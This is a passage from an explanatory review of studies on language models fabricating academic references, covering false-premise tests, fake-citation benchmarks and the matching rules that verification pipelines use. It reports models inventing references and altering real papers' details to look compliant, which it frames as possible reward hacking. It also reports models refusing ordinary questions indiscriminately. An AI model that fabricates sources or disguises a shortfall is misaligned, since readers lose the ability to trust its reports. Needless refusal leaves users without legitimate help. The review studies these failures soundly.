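However, this experiment compared large quotas with small ones and had no condition without a quota. Every prompt required exactly the stated number of references and prohibited empty lists, explanations and apologies. A model that could recall only six suitable papers therefore had no permitted way to report the shortfall. The prompt's phrase "realistic and credible references" could also be interpreted to mean that plausible references were enough.

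Asking for a certain type of publication can also produce faulty references. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, with a volume, issue and page numbers for every article. This is hard to satisfy because researchers in these areas publish much of their best-known work at conferences. Niimi tested both models with step-by-step reasoning on, and again with it off for GPT-5.2 and at its lowest setting for Gemini.

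| Share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers and preprints, against the instruction | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real papers altered to look like journal articles | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabricated | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real and accurate, whatever the type | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

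With reasoning on, the models followed the instruction far more often, but they also altered the details of more real papers to fit it. One reference listed Autoformer, a forecasting method presented at NeurIPS, as an article in an IEEE journal, with an invented volume, issue and page range. The corrupted reference looks more complete than the correct one. A check for journal articles would accept it and reject the correct one.

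Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace "honest constraint violations" with distortions that are harder to detect. That fits Gemini better than GPT-5.2, whose share of accurate references rose by ten percentage points. GPT-5.2 must often have replaced the conference paper with a real journal article. The number of references it fabricated rose from 20 to 27, which is also a small enough increase to be due to chance.

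With reasoning on, the two models fabricated 57 references, 25 of them supposedly surveys or reviews. These are easy to invent because adding "a comprehensive review" to almost any topic gives a plausible title.

### Is the prompt or the model's knowledge to blame?

Naser calls fabrication "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", which implies that better requests could prevent much of it. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a fundamental limitation of the models' "bibliographic knowledge", not to particular prompting strategies. If they are right, rewording a request would do little for a model that does not know the literature.

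Naser's main evidence is the control, in which models explained the same topics without giving references. The software found no references in any of the 3,030 responses. But the general instructions and the question both prohibited citing specific papers. The result shows that models can follow a ban on references, but the control did not test what they do when someone asks an ordinary question without mentioning sources.

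The software could also have missed some references. For the control responses, Naser used a stricter parser, the program that picks references out of text. It counted a reference only if it found at least two of these features:

- an author and year in a recognizable format
- the name of a journal or conference
- a DOI, or a volume with page numbers

A sentence such as "Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017" has at most one of these, so the parser would ignore it, as it would a paper's title on its own. Naser's check of the method sampled only references the software had already extracted, so it could not reveal omissions. The ban probably kept informal citations rare, but the count of zero covers only formal ones.

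A model that gives no references cannot invent any, so even a perfect control would not explain why a model that does give references invents some and not others. Leaving out references may also move the errors into the text. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without constraints more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but such a shift would matter because unsupported claims are harder to check than references.

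Xu and colleagues have better evidence that a model's knowledge affects whether it invents references. They repeated each request and measured the stability of the answers as one minus the ratio of different titles to total references. A score near one means the model kept naming the same works, and zero means it never repeated a title. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones, and all the other models also repeated valid references more than invalid ones. This suggests that the models were recalling the valid references from training.

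Their argument that the prompt is not the cause is weaker. It relies on finding no consistent effect from settings such as the number of references requested and step-by-step reasoning. But every prompt demanded an exact number of references, so they could not measure how many invented references the models would have left out if allowed to give a shorter list.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues counts against the strong version of both views. The prompt matters, because Claude's confirmed share ranged from 10.6% to 47.5% across prompts while its knowledge stayed the same. But with identical baseline prompts, Claude's confirmed share was more than five times Llama's. The survey request helped Claude but hurt Llama, so the effect of a prompt depends on what the model knows.

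Explanations based on the request and on the model's knowledge are compatible. Most plausibly, the request determines which works a model has to name, and the model's training determines whether it can name them. A date window or an obscure topic rules out many of the works that the model knows best. Naser attributes the higher rate of invented references in requests for recent papers to the scarcity of those papers in training data.

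Whether the model then invents a reference also depends on how readily it gives a short list. Naser's prompt told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. Most models wrote between 6,800 and 9,000 references over the whole study. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano wrote about half as many or fewer, and had the lowest hallucination rates. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident. That may be right, but if these two models picked five papers from every list they received, those papers would make up more than 80% of their references and would lower their rates whether or not the models were cautious.

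None of these studies put the same questions to the same models twice, asking once for exactly eight references and once for up to eight, with none as an acceptable answer. That comparison would test the effect of the quota more directly. If the second version mainly removed invented references, the quota would account for much of the problem.

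## What happens when the prompt itself contains something invented?

People sometimes ask a model about a work that does not exist. A reader might find the invented Brown and Wilson article on code watermarking in a published bibliography and ask a chatbot to summarize it. This is a false-premise prompt, because it treats something invented as real. Evaluators write such prompts on purpose to test whether a model responds as if the premise were true.

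In a false-premise test, the evaluator invents the reference and puts it in the prompt. Unlike a detection benchmark, the test gives the model no hint that anything might be false.

### How the test works

Fan and colleagues ran a test of this kind alongside their main benchmark, HalluHard. With one of their invented titles as the example, the procedure goes like this:

1. Invent a title that sounds like real research, such as "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials".
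2. Search for it to confirm that no such paper exists. Drop any title that comes close to a real one, because a model might reasonably answer about the real paper.
3. Ask a question that assumes the paper exists, such as who wrote it.
4. Label the response. The model may object that there is no such paper, abstain by saying that it doesn't know, or elaborate by naming authors.

A model fails when it elaborates on the invented paper. Without search, it cannot establish that a paper doesn't exist, since the paper may have come out after the model's training ended. In a closed-book test, abstaining is therefore at least as good as saying the paper doesn't exist.

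Some responses are harder to label. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about invented names. A Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei", an invented plant, as a flowering species native to Mexico, and added that this was all it could confidently say. Bang and colleagues generally count a response as accepting an invented thing if it gives any information about it, so a caveat like this does not improve the model's score.

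### Why the test needs real questions too

As with detection sets, a model that rejected every title would get a perfect score if the test included only invented ones. Evaluators therefore need to ask about real works too, ideally in the same words.

HalluLens tests models with two sets of invented names. For the first, the researchers made 8,000 names by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked the results against databases of real names. For the second, they had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products, and ran web searches to confirm that the names were unused. Models often recognize that names they generated themselves are not real, so the team had two models propose names and a third combine them.

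The prompts then asked for information about each name, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A grading model classified whether each response treated the named thing as real, and it matched human judgments 94.8% of the time. In a separate test, the same models received 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia articles they had probably seen in training. The table shows five of the 13 models, all released by 2024.

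| Model | Mixed names accepted | Made-up businesses, events and products accepted | Real questions declined | Real questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% | 17.3% |

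Llama 3.1 8B did much better than GPT-4o on invented names, but it also declined 83% of the real questions, so many of its refusals were indiscriminate. Llama 3.1 405B seems better at telling real names from invented ones. It declined the same share of real questions as Claude 3 Sonnet but accepted less than a fifth as many mixed names. Google's Gemma models did well on invented medicines only because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not.

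This is only a rough control. The questions about real subjects are for a single fact, such as who played flute on a certain song, while those about invented names are for a general description. A model might decline one kind of question more often than the other, regardless of whether it has the relevant information.

### Invented papers against obscure ones

Fan and colleagues match real and invented items more closely. Their experiment has 350 short questions in seven sets of 50. Geography, history and science have one set each, on facts that are either invented or extremely obscure. Arts and research have two sets each, one about invented works and one about obscure real ones, so the comparison between real and invented works depends on these 200 questions.

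The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations. One of them, on the characteristics of people who donated plasma after recovering from COVID-19, had six. The obscure artworks were by lesser-known artists and had been shown in local galleries. The questions about papers asked for the authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI.

For both papers and artworks, models were more likely to abstain when the work was invented and more likely to give a false answer when it was real but obscure. This seems backward at first, since a model cannot know anything about an invented paper.

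Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented paper leaves no consistent trace in the training data, so the model has no basis for an answer. An obscure paper may have left a few traces, which give the model some chance of guessing right. It then guesses, because training tends to reward guesses. They call this partial knowledge a "dangerous middle zone" between knowing a work and having no trace of it.

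The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what the models had seen in training. The invented titles may also have sounded artificial, and Fan and colleagues do not describe a safeguard like the one in HalluLens against names that models recognize as made up. The type of question may also matter, because a model could know an obscure paper fairly well but not know its DOI.

The questions were also less uniform than the design implies. Fan and colleagues say they used the same templates for real and invented works, but two of their sample questions are not among the templates they list. One asks for the dimensions of a real artwork, and the other asks which gallery represents an invented one.

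They cite HalluLens as support, and some of its results fit. All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than wholly made-up ones. Bang and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but their figures clearly show this pattern. A mixed name such as "Penapis lusitanica" combines words from real names, so its parts may have appeared in a model's training data. But the two groups also cover different subjects, and models may simply accept invented species more readily than invented shops.

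In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues also compared invented businesses and events in places that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often. This result is less helpful because their account of it is contradictory. They report that models accepted the fewest inventions for the middle group, then explain why models hallucinate most about that group.

If familiar pieces do make models more likely to guess, models should treat titles assembled from parts of real papers as real more often than titles invented from scratch. Neither study tried this with papers, but it would be worth testing because most of the fabrications in İlter's corrected audit were assembled this way.

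Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more, especially about obscure works, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

### Fake citations attached to claims

An evaluator can also plant a citation next to a claim and see whether it changes the model's response. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, built the FalseCite dataset for this purpose. It contains 82,000 false claims, about 47,000 from a fact-checking dataset and 35,000 made from wrong answers to science exam questions.

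FalseCite presents each claim twice, once on its own and once with an invented attribution, as in "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." The group formed in 1993. Attributions like this name an organization but no title, author or year, so FalseCite tests whether a model is more likely to accept a false claim when it is attributed to a named source, not whether the model accepts a nonexistent paper as real.

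The researchers either attached sources to claims at random or matched them by topic. GPT-4.1 then labeled each response as hallucinated, not hallucinated or unsure. It had no internet access, so the researchers told it to judge the claim when it could not verify the citation. A hallucination in this test is therefore mainly a response that GPT-4.1 judged factually wrong.

| Responses labeled hallucinated | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
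|---|---|---|---|
| False claim alone | 62.5% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| With a random source | 77.9% | 53.3% | 63.6% |
| With a source that suits the topic | 70.8% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate without a citation and by far the largest increase with one. Mao and colleagues infer that plausible sources work better on stronger models, because matching the source to the topic mattered less for GPT-4o-mini than for the other two. But even for GPT-4o-mini, random sources produced a higher rate than matched ones.

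The grading may have contributed to that. Mao and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 still marked a response as hallucinated if the citation was completely implausible, despite the instruction to judge the claim. Random pairing produces more implausible citations, which would raise the rate in that row regardless of how the models responded. GPT-4.1 also approved false statements. For example, it accepted that the Golden State Warriors play only in California because the team's home games are there. In a separate check on a standard hallucination benchmark, 75.2% of its labels were correct.

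FalseCite contains only false claims, so it cannot show what a fake citation does to a true one. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, filled this gap with AuthorityBench. They took 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, roughly half of them true, and paired each with one real citation and one fabricated one. This gives 220,564 prompts in four equal groups:

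- a true claim with a real citation
- a true claim with a fabricated citation
- a false claim with a real citation
- a false claim with a fabricated citation

The prompts also included every claim without a citation, as a baseline. The citations give an author, a journal or other venue, and a year, but no title. Three models answered the full set and four answered a balanced sample of about 15,000 prompts.

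A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, graded the responses. It received the correct label for the claim and information about the source, and answered only whether the response was a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of responses graded "yes", excluding refusals, which were below 2% for every model. For true claims, Khurana and colleagues interpret a "yes" as the tested model denying a correct fact. The table uses their results for the 15,000-prompt sample.

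| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

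Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the hallucination rate for every model, by about 3 percentage points for DeepSeek and more than 20 for Llama. Khurana and colleagues call this the worst condition for every model, but Gemma 3 and DeepSeek did worse on false claims with no citation. The hallucination rates of 35% to 77% that they report apply only to true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations. Citations affected the rates for law much less.

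Real citations also did harm, raising the rate on true claims for six of the seven models. For GPT 5.4 mini the increase was 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations. Much of the effect therefore comes from having a citation at all. But "real" here means only that the publication exists. By design, half of all the citations come from a different field than the claim, and the real citations for general knowledge all come from the other three fields. A model could often reasonably object to such a citation, and a yes-or-no label cannot show whether it rejected the claim or only the source.

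Khurana and colleagues describe the result for true claims as a failure "under authority pressure". That description is hard to reconcile with the design, because a model that deferred to a fabricated citation would agree with the accompanying claim, and would therefore be right if the claim were true.

Suspicion explains some of the results better. If a citation makes a model more likely to reject the claim it accompanies, errors should rise on true claims and fall on false ones. This happened with Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude, the three models with the largest increases on true claims. Fabricated citations lowered their error rates on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points. Suspicion does not explain the results for the Gemma models and Phi-4, whose error rates rose on both kinds of claim.

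The grading is another possible explanation. The grader, Qwen3-8B, had information about the source, so it may have marked some responses as hallucinated because they repeated a fabricated citation, even when they correctly accepted the claim. Khurana and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The results for false claims also conflict with FalseCite, where fake attributions made all three models worse. The two tests used different models and graders, and the wording of the attributions may also matter. In AuthorityBench, openings such as "According to [source]" were among the riskiest for most models, and FalseCite relies on such phrases. A bare name and year did the least harm in six of the seven models. The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference.

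### An invented detail in a medical case

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Examples include a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. Physicians checked the cases before six models interpreted them.

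A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a response passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or did not mention the detail.

With default settings, the average rate was 66%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%, and a distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller version trained to imitate a larger one, had the highest, at over 80%. Adding one line to the prompt to warn that the case might contain inaccuracies cut the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

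Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o, but adding a warning to the prompt reduced this to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of the invented details, but usually did so only when warned.

The warning may also make models dismiss rare but real tests and diseases. These figures don't measure that, because every case contained a fabrication, so a model that treated every unfamiliar term as suspect would score well. To measure it, the researchers would need matching cases that contain rare but real terms.

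Medical rates also provide little direct evidence about references. A doctor is unlikely to put a false detail in a prompt deliberately but may well copy one from a faulty record, and the consequences differ from those of a bad citation. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) argue that an orthodontic clinician acting on a fabricated treatment protocol is different from one acting on a fabricated citation, yet a single hallucination rate counts both fabrications equally.

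### Accepting a falsehood and inventing one

A model can agree with a falsehood even when it has the right information. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, an article from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gives the example of asking a chatbot whether a film contains a scene that isn't in it. The chatbot will most likely say no, but if the user pushes the idea, many models agree and invent the scene. A model that makes up references on a specialized topic does so without this pressure, more often because it has too little information about real papers.

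The two tasks also differ in that a model asked who wrote a certain paper has one title to recognize, while a model asked for eight references has to produce the titles itself. "I don't know" is a complete answer to the first request but fails the second.

A model's score on false premises therefore does not necessarily predict how well it writes references. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning abstained more than the version without it. But when it had to answer research questions and cite sources without search, 28.1% of its claims had a reference that was nonexistent or wrong in its details. GPT-4o accepted two-thirds of the mixed names in HalluLens but answered more of the real questions correctly than any other model, although those questions asked for facts, not references.

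The best way to find out how closely the two failures are related is to measure both in the same models. Allaf and Ozcan measured both in their audit of five models. Of their 100 questions, 45 name something that does not exist, and they also checked the models' own citations against PubMed and Crossref. Ravichander and colleagues instead asked models for papers that support a false claim. A model that responds with an invented title has both gone along with the claim and made up a source, and the score does not separate the two failures.

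A model's own invented reference can also become a false premise, because its earlier answers in a conversation are part of the next prompt. Fan and colleagues measured the share of incorrect references in the first answer to a research question that came back later in the conversation. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The model may have made some of these errors again anyway, such as a wrong year for a real paper. That is less likely for wholly invented works, since Xu and colleagues found that models seldom produce the same invalid reference twice when asked afresh.

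## How does an evaluator decide that a reference does not exist?

Evaluators can only infer that a reference is invented, by searching the places where the paper should appear and finding nothing similar. A benchmark can produce hundreds of thousands of references, so most evaluators use a verification pipeline, software that extracts references from text, looks them up in indexes and labels each one. Pipelines differ in how close a match they require, so they can give the same reference different labels.

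### The steps of a pipeline

One of the sample test items shown earlier credits a real paper to the wrong people: Alex Brown and James Wilson, "A Watermark for Large Language Models", International Conference on Machine Learning, 2023. A typical pipeline would process it like this:

1. Extract the fields. A parser separates the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and any DOI.
2. Query the indexes. The software looks up the DOI, if there is one, and searches for the title. It gets back a few candidate records, probably including the real paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues.
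3. Score the candidates. The software compares each record with the reference, field by field, and combines the results into one number.
4. Apply a threshold. The best score determines the label.
5. Check a sample by hand. People look up some of the references themselves and count how often they disagree with the software.

Errors can enter at the first step, when each reference is split into fields. Zhao and colleagues asked models to use a fixed layout so that simple rules could do the splitting, and they labeled a reference "unresolved" if the parser could not read it. Published papers are harder to parse. Xu and colleagues used GROBID, a program that extracts references from PDF files. If a reference matched nothing, they had a language model extract the fields again and then repeated the search.

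The verdict also depends on which indexes the evaluator searches. Zhao and colleagues looked up each DOI in Crossref, then searched Semantic Scholar and Crossref by title, taking up to five candidates from each. Xu and colleagues searched their own earlier results, then DBLP, Google Scholar and finally the general web, stopping as soon as they found a match. Adding an index can only raise a reference's best score. It helps the evaluator find real papers that the other indexes lack, but it also makes an invented title more likely to resemble a real one.

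### Three rules for a match

Zhao and colleagues score each candidate with a weighted sum:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap between the authors' last names, and v is the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The year term y is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the years differ by one, and 0 otherwise. A reference is "existing" if its best score is at least 0.85, "fabricated" if its best score is below 0.60 or the search finds no candidate, and unresolved otherwise.

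Naser scores each reference from 0 to 100, with a weight of 0.6 for the title and 0.2 each for the authors and the year. A score of 80 or more makes a reference "confirmed", and 65 to 79 makes it "probable". Naser counts only confirmed references as real in the main results.

Xu and colleagues compare only titles, because they want to find untraceable works rather than errors in the details of real ones. They count the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other (the Levenshtein distance) and convert this into a similarity from 0 to 1. They treat a reference as valid if the similarity is above 0.9. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), a toolkit for checking bibliographies, adopted the same measure and threshold.

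For the Brown and Wilson reference, the title, year and venue match perfectly, but none of the authors match. The formula used by Zhao and colleagues gives 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, so the reference is unresolved. Naser's formula gives 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, which is just enough to confirm it. Under the title-only rule, it is valid.

The table adds two more cases. One is the AugMix paper, which 16 papers cite under an incorrect title. The other is an invented work, "A Watermark for Large Language Models: A Comprehensive Review", listed with the real paper's authors, year and conference. The scores for both are calculated from the published rules, assuming that each search finds the real paper.

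| Reference | Zhao and colleagues | Naser | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, invented authors | 0.80, unresolved | 80, confirmed | Valid |
| Real paper, wrong title (AugMix) | About 0.95, existing | 86, confirmed | Invalid |
| Invented review, real authors | 1.00, existing | 85, confirmed | Invalid |

The invented review scores so well because of how the pipelines compare titles. Zhao and colleagues use the token-set ratio, which gives the maximum score when one title contains every word of the other. Naser divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined, which gives 6/8, or 0.75. The correct authors and year then make up for the lower title score. The Levenshtein similarity is about 0.6, so the title-only rule rejects the review. Invented reviews like this one were common in Niimi's tests.

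All three rules give the same result for the references in the last two rows, although only one leads to a real paper. Both references have a title that partly matches and other details that match fully. A person could tell them apart by searching for the review itself.

A stricter rule sets a minimum for each field, so a good title cannot make up for the wrong authors. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) counts a reference as verified only if the title similarity is at least 0.90, the author similarity is at least 0.50 and the first author's surname matches exactly. These conditions apply even when the DOI is correct. The Brown and Wilson reference fails under this rule, but so would an otherwise correct reference that lists the wrong coauthor first.

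Shi and colleagues write their rule as a product in which each field counts as 1 if it is consistent with the record and 0 if it isn't. A single inconsistent field makes the product 0, and the reference is then classified as fake. The instructions they give their judging model, described earlier, are more lenient.

### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold for title similarity accepts invented references that resemble real ones, and a high threshold rejects real references with small mistakes. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) measured this trade-off by comparing three thresholds with a hand check of the same 115 references. The published figures imply that 34 of the references were real and 81 invented. The numbers in the 95% row and the last column are calculated from those figures.

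| Title threshold | Invented references accepted | Real references rejected | Hallucination rate by this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 8 | 3 | 66% |
| 95% | About 5 | 6 | About 71% |

The true rate in this sample was 70%, and the choice of threshold alone could move the measured rate by about 20 percentage points. The researchers chose a 90% threshold because it was as accurate overall as 95% and rejected fewer real references. That makes sense for a tool that labels individual references, but 95% would have given a better estimate of the rate here, because the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected references almost cancel out. The sample is too small to show that this would happen elsewhere, and the researchers recommend testing the threshold again for each new use.

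Xu and colleagues support their threshold by noting that only 0.4% of references from published papers had a title similarity of 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of model-generated references. The 0.4% figure suggests that the rule rarely rejects real papers. But the 50.3% figure is the study's overall hallucination rate, so it is not evidence for the threshold. Scores for the generated references also rise gradually, with no clear gap between real and invented works, so a different threshold would have produced a different rate.

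The same threshold is also stricter for short titles than for long ones. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" has 37 characters, so a similarity above 0.9 allows at most three edits. Changing "Large" to "Small" takes five edits and makes the reference invalid. In a title twice as long, the same change would pass, even though the changed title could just as easily belong to a different paper.

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the cutoff. In Naser's results, lowering it from 80 to 65 cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 56.8% to 22.8%. Naser reserves the word "fabrication" for scores below 30, which only 6.0% of the hallucinated references received, or about 2.5% of all references.

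Naser treats titles with similarity scores from 50 to 64 as corrupted versions of real ones and concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones. Zhao and colleagues label everything below 0.60 fabricated, because at that level the reference and the record typically share only generic words. The two scales are not equivalent, because the pipelines measure title similarity differently. But on either scale, an evaluator cannot tell from a low score whether a model garbled a real title or made up one that resembles an unrelated paper's.

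### What the checks found

Zhao and colleagues looked up 100 references, some from each label, in Google Scholar and DBLP. They agreed with the software on 75. The two definite labels were mostly correct. Of the 32 references labeled "existing", 31 existed. Of the 33 labeled "fabricated", 29 were fabricated, two were real and two remained uncertain.

The unresolved label is the weak point, because 16 of the 35 unresolved references in the sample were fabricated and only 4 were real. For Claude Sonnet's baseline answers, the software labeled 15.7% of references fabricated and 46.2% unresolved. If the unresolved ones split as they did in the sample, another 21% of the references were fabricated, for a total of about 37%. Across all models and prompts, the same adjustment gives fabrication rates between 33% and 75%.

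The adjusted figure is rough. With only 35 references, sampling error alone gives a range of about 30% to 44% for Claude's baseline. The sample also mixes all four models, and Claude cited real papers more often than the others, so its unresolved references may include a higher share of real ones than the sample does. Even so, the original 15.7% is almost certainly too low.

Naser's study made the opposite error, labelling as hallucinated some references that GPT-4.1-mini judged to be real. The model, rather than a person, checked 225 references, 75 from each label, by searching the web for each title and its authors. It judged all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 hallucinated ones to be real.

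The main results nevertheless count every probable reference as hallucinated. If a model cites a real paper but leaves out one word of its ten-word title and gets the year wrong, the reference scores 74 and counts as hallucinated. Applying the check's results to all 69,557 references, and treating everything it did not confirm as invented, gives a rate of about 17% instead of 41.7%. That estimate relies on GPT-4.1-mini's judgment, and a reference to a paper it classifies as real may still contain wrong details. The strict threshold therefore gives a reasonable count of references that fail to match closely, but it greatly overstates how many are invented.

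Naser calls the rates "conservative estimates of true hallucination" because some of the references counted as hallucinated proved to be real. That makes the rates too high, but readers would normally take a conservative estimate to be too low. Naser later describes the rates more accurately as upper bounds.

Xu and colleagues had the best results. They checked 400 references labelled valid and 400 labelled invalid, and agreed with all of the valid labels and 392 of the invalid ones. The eight references wrongly labelled invalid were four sources that were not papers, three poorly indexed works and one work from outside the field. Models seem to rarely cite real works that are hard to find, but the same rule raises many more false alarms in published bibliographies, where nearly every reference is real.

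These checks test the labels against the study's own definition of a valid reference, which depends on the title, so they do not show that the other details were right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline may miss hallucinated references that closely resemble real papers, so their rates probably understate the share of corrupted references.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the share of references that are hallucinated without labeling individual ones. The researchers matched references from published work against Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to clean up titles that failed to match, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. They then subtracted the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into wide use, and attributed the excess to hallucination.

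Subtracting the unmatched share from an earlier period removes the pipeline's usual error rate without anyone having to identify each mistake. It assumes that this error rate has not changed. If authors began citing more blog posts or software, the unmatched share would rise even if they cited nothing invented. A generation benchmark has no earlier period to subtract, but its evaluators can run the pipeline on references they know to be real and see how many it rejects.

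The study also accepts a work if Google Scholar consistently shows others citing the same title. Xu and colleagues count the untraceable 2018 article on tampered computer chips as a ghost citation, but it might count as valid by this standard.

### Language models as judges

An evaluator can also ask a language model whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models this way on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. On average, they accepted 27 of the invalid references but only 15 of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 27 of the 100 references correctly.

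Guessing alone would not produce results so far below chance. The cause may partly be that the question didn't match the labels. The prompt asked whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate, but the pipeline labelled references valid by title alone. A model that rejected a reference because its year was wrong could therefore be marked incorrect. This might explain why the models rejected so many references labelled valid, but not why they accepted so many labelled invalid.

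It is also unclear how much the models searched the web. Xu and colleagues turned on web search through a third-party service, which they note may not activate the developers' own search tools, so the models may have judged many of the references from memory.

Shi and colleagues' software always searches for the reference instead of leaving that choice to the model, which only compares the reference with the search results. On the real-world part of their test set, the tool was 95% accurate when real and fake references were given equal weight. By the same measure, the general-purpose models scored between 47% (Mixtral) and 80% (Gemini 3 Pro). The gap between 80% and 95% is a better guide to the value of guaranteed searching than the gap between 38% and 95%, because the 38% comes from different models tested on different references.

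The tool skips the search in one case, when a new reference closely resembles one it has already verified. It stores verified references as lists of numbers that represent their content, and accepts a new reference if its cosine similarity to a stored one is above 0.92. A reference that differs from a verified one only in an author's surname could plausibly pass this way.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) presents a similar system, CiteTracer, which correctly sorted 97.55% of 2,450 artificially altered references into three classes. The references were in BibTeX, which already separates the fields, so the figure doesn't account for errors from parsing PDF files.

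Newer models may also be better at detecting fabricated references without special software. In a pilot for *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9 of 10 fabricated references. It missed one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication, a weakness that title matching shares. Ten references are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

A model that judges references still needs a rule for what counts as real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives its judge one reference at a time and up to three searches. If the title points to a real work but some details are wrong, the judge checks whether the remaining details uniquely identify that work. The Brown and Wilson reference would probably count as real, because its title, conference and year point to one paper. If the wrong authors and other details identified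 a different real paper, the reference would count as fabricated.

The instructions are less clear about searches that find nothing. A reference counts as fabricated if no work with its title appears anywhere on the open web, but as unverifiable if three searches produce no definite evidence either way. A reference to an obscure thesis could fit both descriptions, so its label depends on how the judge interprets an empty result.

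*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) combines a matching rule with a model. Its pipeline first looks up each reference in OpenAlex, then sends only partial or missing matches to GPT-5.4-mini, which searches the web. The web search helps when a model cites a preprint but OpenAlex lists the published version, or when OpenAlex has not yet added the work. The researchers chose a judge that was not among the models tested, and two experts reviewed 200 of the final labels.

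### Dead links and the Wayback Machine

Models with web search often cite web pages, and no index lists every page that has ever existed. Rao and colleagues therefore checked dead links against the Wayback Machine and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy of the page. Their software treated a link as dead if the connection failed or the site returned any error except 403 ("forbidden"), which many sites send to automated visitors.

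Real pages missing from the archive count as invented, so its gaps make the measured rates too high. Rao and colleagues nevertheless give the archive's incompleteness as one reason for calling their rates conservative lower bounds.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the archive holds a share c of the real pages that have since gone offline, and no copies of invented ones. The share of links that are truly invented is then:

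invented = dead without a copy − dead with a copy × (1 − c)/c

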